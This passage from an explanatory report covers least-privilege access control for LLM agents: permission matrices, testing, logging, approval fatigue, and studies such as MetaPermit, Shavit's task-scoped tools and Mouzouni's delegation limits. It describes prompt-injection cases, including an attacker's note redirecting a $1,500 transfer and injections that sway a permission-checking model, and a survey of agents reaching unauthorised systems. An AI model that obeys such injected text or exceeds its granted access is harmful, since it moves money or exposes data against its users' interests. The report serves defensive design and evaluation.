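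The tester should also use an account whose own role allows the operation. If the chatbot's cell for exporting the customer table wrongly contained a 1, an ordinary customer's attempt to export the table through the chatbot would still fail because of the customer's role, but an administrator's attempt would succeed and expose the mistake.

A cell passes if the software refuses the call and the data is unchanged afterwards. Ordinary code returns the same result for the same call, so one call per cell is strong evidence, whereas a test of a model needs many attempts. The tester should still try expired tokens and alternative spellings of arguments, because earlier checks had flaws there. A script can repeat these tests whenever someone changes the matrix, the check or a tool. It should also call the 17 permitted operations to detect whether a new version has broken the chatbot.

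Such tests find real faults. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) describes a prototype that supplies company documents to AI agents. During development, one connector delivered documents without recording which department's roles could read them, so content could leak between departments. A set of seven permission tests caught this before release.

### Logs and reviews

A refused call can mean that someone is attacking the chatbot or that a legitimate task lacks a permission. To tell which, Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, its role and scope, the action and resource, the user it acted for, the time, and an identifier that links records of the same request across systems. Microsoft considers a log of the model's replies alone useless for an investigation. Logging permitted calls as well helps identify permissions that nobody has used for months, which are candidates for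 removal.

Microsoft also calls for regular access reviews and for fresh approval when a workflow changes materially. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a version-controlled register of tools that records each tool's permissions and when its review expires. The retailer could go further and have the permission check treat a grant as a 0 once its review expires. A forgotten grant would then stop working and lead to a complaint instead of staying open indefinitely.

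### What the main guidance requires

Excessive agency is OWASP's term for a system in which a model can cause damage because it has too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that it ranks third on the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. It ranked sixth in 2025. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that supports the project, saying that this edition was the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of incident data.

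In September 2026, specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, published guidance for companies already running or developing agents. The table compares its main points, as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, with OWASP's 2025 entry and Microsoft's guidance.

| Subject | OWASP | Microsoft | SANS and AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
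| Operations | Fewest tools, with narrow functions | An approved list of tools, with explicit permission for high-impact ones | Default deny at every tool call |
| Identity | Act with the user's rights, at minimum scope | Give the agent its own identity and record any user it acts for | Retrieve only what the user could see in the ordinary application |
| Human approval | High-impact actions | Deletions, exports and changes to permissions, among others | High-impact actions, however confident the system is |
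| Changes over time | No review procedure | Access reviews, temporary privileges | Continuous monitoring, automatic suspension |

All three put the decision in software outside the model. They differ most on identity. OWASP is mainly concerned about an extension that serves one user but connects with an account that can read everyone's files. Microsoft is more concerned about shared accounts, which make it impossible to tell who authorised an action. The retailer can address both concerns by giving each agent its own account and checking the user's rights.

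They also differ on monitoring. OWASP says that logs and rate limits do not prevent excessive agency but can reduce the damage. The SANS and AWS guidance relies on them more, with "circuit breakers" that automatically suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold. It recommends collecting at least 30 days of normal behaviour before tuning the detection rules. As Help Net Security points out, the riskiest agents are running during those 30 days, whereas default deny works from the first day.

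### Functions lost to least privilege

Each 0 in the matrix can deprive the retailer of a useful function. Suppose the chatbot passes 1,000 refund requests a month to staff, who spend five minutes on each. The 0 in its refund cell then creates about 83 hours of staff work a month. The retailer can compare this with the fraud it would expect if the chatbot issued refunds itself.

Shavit, of the security firm Silverfort, tested narrower permissions that change with each task. A model listed the tools that each user's request needed, and ordinary code blocked all the others. In replays of logged AgentDojo runs, the attack success rate fell from 45.7% to 10.2%, but the code also blocked a call in 16.2% of the tasks without an attack. The lists averaged 4.1 tools, while the agents had between 11 and 28 available, so an agent with every tool has far more than a typical task needs. However, about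 15% of tasks needed a tool that the model had left off the list.

Exempting lookups of the user's own data reduced the share of blocked tasks to 8.8% and did not change how often attackers reached a harmful step. The retailer should not copy this exemption for its public chatbot, where looking up a stranger's order is itself harmful.

The replays used logs from GPT-4o. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, none of 20 injections succeeded even without a defence, so the security figures apply to an older, weaker agent. The replays also assumed that an agent never finds another route after a refusal. This makes the figures for blocked tasks pessimistic, since a live agent might finish a task with the tools it still has.

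### Roles that multiply and permissions that accumulate

A matrix is easy to read while it is small. If the retailer operated five brands in three countries and gave every combination of brand, country and front end its own row, its four front ends would need 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 rows. With 30 operations, there would be 1,800 cells to maintain. At one minute per cell, a full review would take 30 hours.

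Most of those rows are unnecessary if the software checks brand and country separately, as part of the scope of the records. This is a simple form of attribute-based access control, in which rules refer to properties of the user, the record or the request. AWS supports a mixture of the two approaches, so a rule can combine a user's role with the arguments of a tool call. A rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. Each distinction makes more work for programmers, and AWS advises organisations to choose a level of detail that does not overburden software development.

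Permissions also tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad role for reading data because that role is quick to set up. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team adds broader write access than necessary and never revisits the design. People notice a missing permission immediately because something stops working, but no one complains about an unnecessary one until someone misuses it.

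Many of the figures on how common this is come from firms that sell security products. Identra's *What is excessive agency?* cites a 2025 survey for SailPoint, an identity-management software company, in which 39% of organisations said AI agents had accessed unauthorised systems. Shavit's count of tools is better evidence of excess permissions, though it comes from a benchmark, because the survey relies on organisations' own reports and doesn't show what permissions their agents had.

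Microsoft recommends keeping an agent's fixed role small and adding privileges only for the duration of a task. AWS says an agent's fixed role on its platform covers everything the agent does, but the agent can obtain temporary credentials with narrower permissions. An attacker who takes over the agent's program could still use the fixed role, so that role should be narrow too.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

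Human approval lets the retailer keep a risky function without letting the model run it alone. But somebody has to read each request, and harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks. One of Shavit's less restrictive designs flagged 25.4% of ordinary tasks. At a similar rate, a chatbot with 1,000 conversations a day, one of them an attack, would give the reviewer about 250 false alarms for each real attack. The work-order system described earlier raised few false alarms.

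Academic measurements of how quickly people stop reading an agent's approval requests are hard to find, so the retailer could measure this itself by inserting harmless test requests that staff should refuse and counting how many they approve.

A second model can remove some of the false alarms. Shavit had GPT-5.2 review flagged calls without showing it any tool output, which is where an attacker's text would be. In the strictest design, it cleared 23 of 73 harmless calls and one of 238 malicious ones. The reviewer still saw the calls' arguments, which an attacker could have written, but none of the attacks targeted it.

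Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, warn that even experts may approve "convincingly wrong" plans. For high-risk work they recommend that an expert review the whole plan before the first step runs, because approving steps one at a time does not correct a bad plan. Ordinary code should also write the approval request, including the amount and recipient, from the proposed call, so the employee does not have to rely on the model's explanation.

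The approval must also come from the right person. Mouzouni examined the documentation of four agent platforms, from Microsoft, Salesforce, AWS and Google, for three safeguards: the approval travels outside the agent's environment, the agent cannot read or write to that channel, and the approver authenticates separately. No platform enforced all three. A separate login for approvals could have stopped the ServiceNow attacker from confirming his own actions.

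### Fixed roles or permissions for each task

Critics of fixed rules argue that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might properly do. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Alice asks an agent to return $1,500 to Bob. A note from an attacker called Eve tells the agent to send the money to her instead. Both transfers use the same tool, so a rule about tools cannot distinguish them, and a rule about recipients would have to list everyone Alice might pay.

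In MetaPermit, a language model answers five multiple-choice questions about each proposed call:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the goal clear?
- Does the action risk irreversible harm or disclose private data?
- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the user's request justify the arguments?

Fixed rules then turn the answers into a decision. Alice never mentioned Eve, so the answer to the last question is no and the rules block the payment.

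There are 96 possible combinations of answers, so a person can check every decision the rules could make, but nobody can know in advance which answers the model will give. Ma and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each, and the final decision was the same every time for only 42% of the queries. For a model that simply answered "allow" or "deny", the figure was 32%. The abstract describes this relative increase as "31% more consistent". A lookup in an unchanged matrix would give the same decision every time for all 50 queries.

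With the model Qwen3-235B, MetaPermit reduced the attack success rate from 26.5% to zero across seven groups of tasks. The share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 62.4% to 50.1%. Most of the loss came from open-ended tasks involving shopping, daily life and GitHub, where completion fell from 45–69% to 9–19%. Flexible permissions should be most useful for varied tasks like these. The information-flow system CaMeL completed none of them.

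Ma and colleagues also say that retrieved text cannot affect the first two answers, because those answers depend only on the user's request. But in their implementation, one model produces all five answers together from input that includes tool results. When they tested 95 malicious calls with an injection that revealed the rules, the first two answers changed from blocking to allowing in 2.1% and 1.1% of cases. Random variation could explain these changes, but the design does not prevent an injection from causing them. None of the 95 calls got through, because the answer about the arguments blocked them all.

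The case against fixed rules is weaker for a business with a few well-defined tasks. The retailer's rule that refunds go back to the original card covers every customer without listing them individually. An auditor can read that rule and a tester can check it. A staff assistant that handles unpredictable requests is harder to cover with fixed rules.

Del Rosario and colleagues propose combining a role, which sets a lasting upper limit on what an agent may do, with a smaller set of tools for each task. If a model chooses the smaller set badly, the agent may fail at the task or have more tools than it needs, but it cannot exceed the role. For the retailer, the matrix would set the limit, and a system such as MetaPermit could only refuse calls that the matrix would otherwise allow.

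### Agents with less authority than their users

Mouzouni proposes an upper limit that depends on the user. If *P*(*u*) is the set of operations user *u* may perform, and *P*(*a*) is the set that an agent acting for *u* may perform, then:

*P*(*a*) ⊂ *P*(*u*)

The agent may do only what the user can do, and must be barred from at least one of those things. For any operation they share, the agent must need at least as much approval as the user. The software checks these conditions when someone registers the agent. For example, an agent might read documents freely, need a click from the user to send an internal message, and need a separate login to sign a contract. It cannot perform some actions at all, such as dismissing an employee.

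The rule stops an agent from having more authority than its user, but it does not guarantee least privilege. If an administrator can perform 100 operations, an agent that can perform 99 of them still satisfies the rule. The designer still has to decide which operations the agent needs. The rule also sets no limit for a public chatbot without a signed-in user.

Mouzouni tested five attack scenarios on invented company data. Role-based control blocked four, and the full system blocked all five. Role-based control missed an email containing confidential prices because the user's role allowed it. The full system stopped the email by requiring separate approval for any outside email, regardless of content, so a person still had to notice the prices. A front-end matrix with a 0 for email would also have blocked it, but would have prevented the agent from sending any email.

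### A formula for assigning roles

Ganie (2025), in *Securing AI Agents*, proposes RBAC for industrial agents and tries to calculate which role each user should have. In simplified notation, the formula minimises:

*J* = Σᵢ Σ { π(*i*, *j*) : *j* ∉ *P*(*i*) } + λ Σᵣ φ(*P*ᵣ)

Here *P*(*i*) contains the permissions of user *i*'s role, and π(*i*, *j*) is the potential loss if the user improperly gains or attempts permission *j*. The second part is the cost of administering all the roles, weighted by λ.

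The formula adds up the risks of permissions that a role *lacks*, so it does not measure what Ganie intends. Suppose an employee could be a support worker or an administrator, and the only difference is that administrators can export the customer table, at a risk of $200,000. The support role scores $200,000 and the administrator role scores zero. The administration cost is the same either way, since it covers every role whether or not anyone has it. Choosing roles by this formula would therefore make everyone an administrator. Ganie's adjustment for two-step login multiplies each user's risk by a constant, which does not make the narrower role score better.

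A formula for least privilege would count the permissions a user has but does not need. If *N*(*i*) is the set user *i* needs, the designer should minimise

Σᵢ Σ { π(*i*, *j*) : *j* ∈ *P*(*i*) and *j* ∉ *N*(*i*) }

while requiring that *N*(*i*) ⊆ *P*(*i*), since otherwise the safest role would be an empty one.

Ganie reports attack tests on a prototype. Of 30 prompt injections, 22 succeeded without access control, six with RBAC, and one with RBAC and two-step login. With only 30 attempts in each condition, the drop from six to one could be due to chance. In the paper's example, the injection asks the agent to reveal a database password. A permission check cannot prevent this if the password is already in the model's input. The paper also doesn't explain why a second login step would stop an injection typed by someone already logged in.

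In a separate test, the prototype's RBAC blocked 44 of 50 unauthorised requests, such as a client trying to change an agent's configuration. A correct check would have refused every request that the user's role did not allow. Ganie does not explain why the other six were not blocked. The cause could have been wrong permissions, operations that bypassed the check, or attackers using someone else's account. Calling each forbidden operation directly from a known account would have distinguished between these causes.
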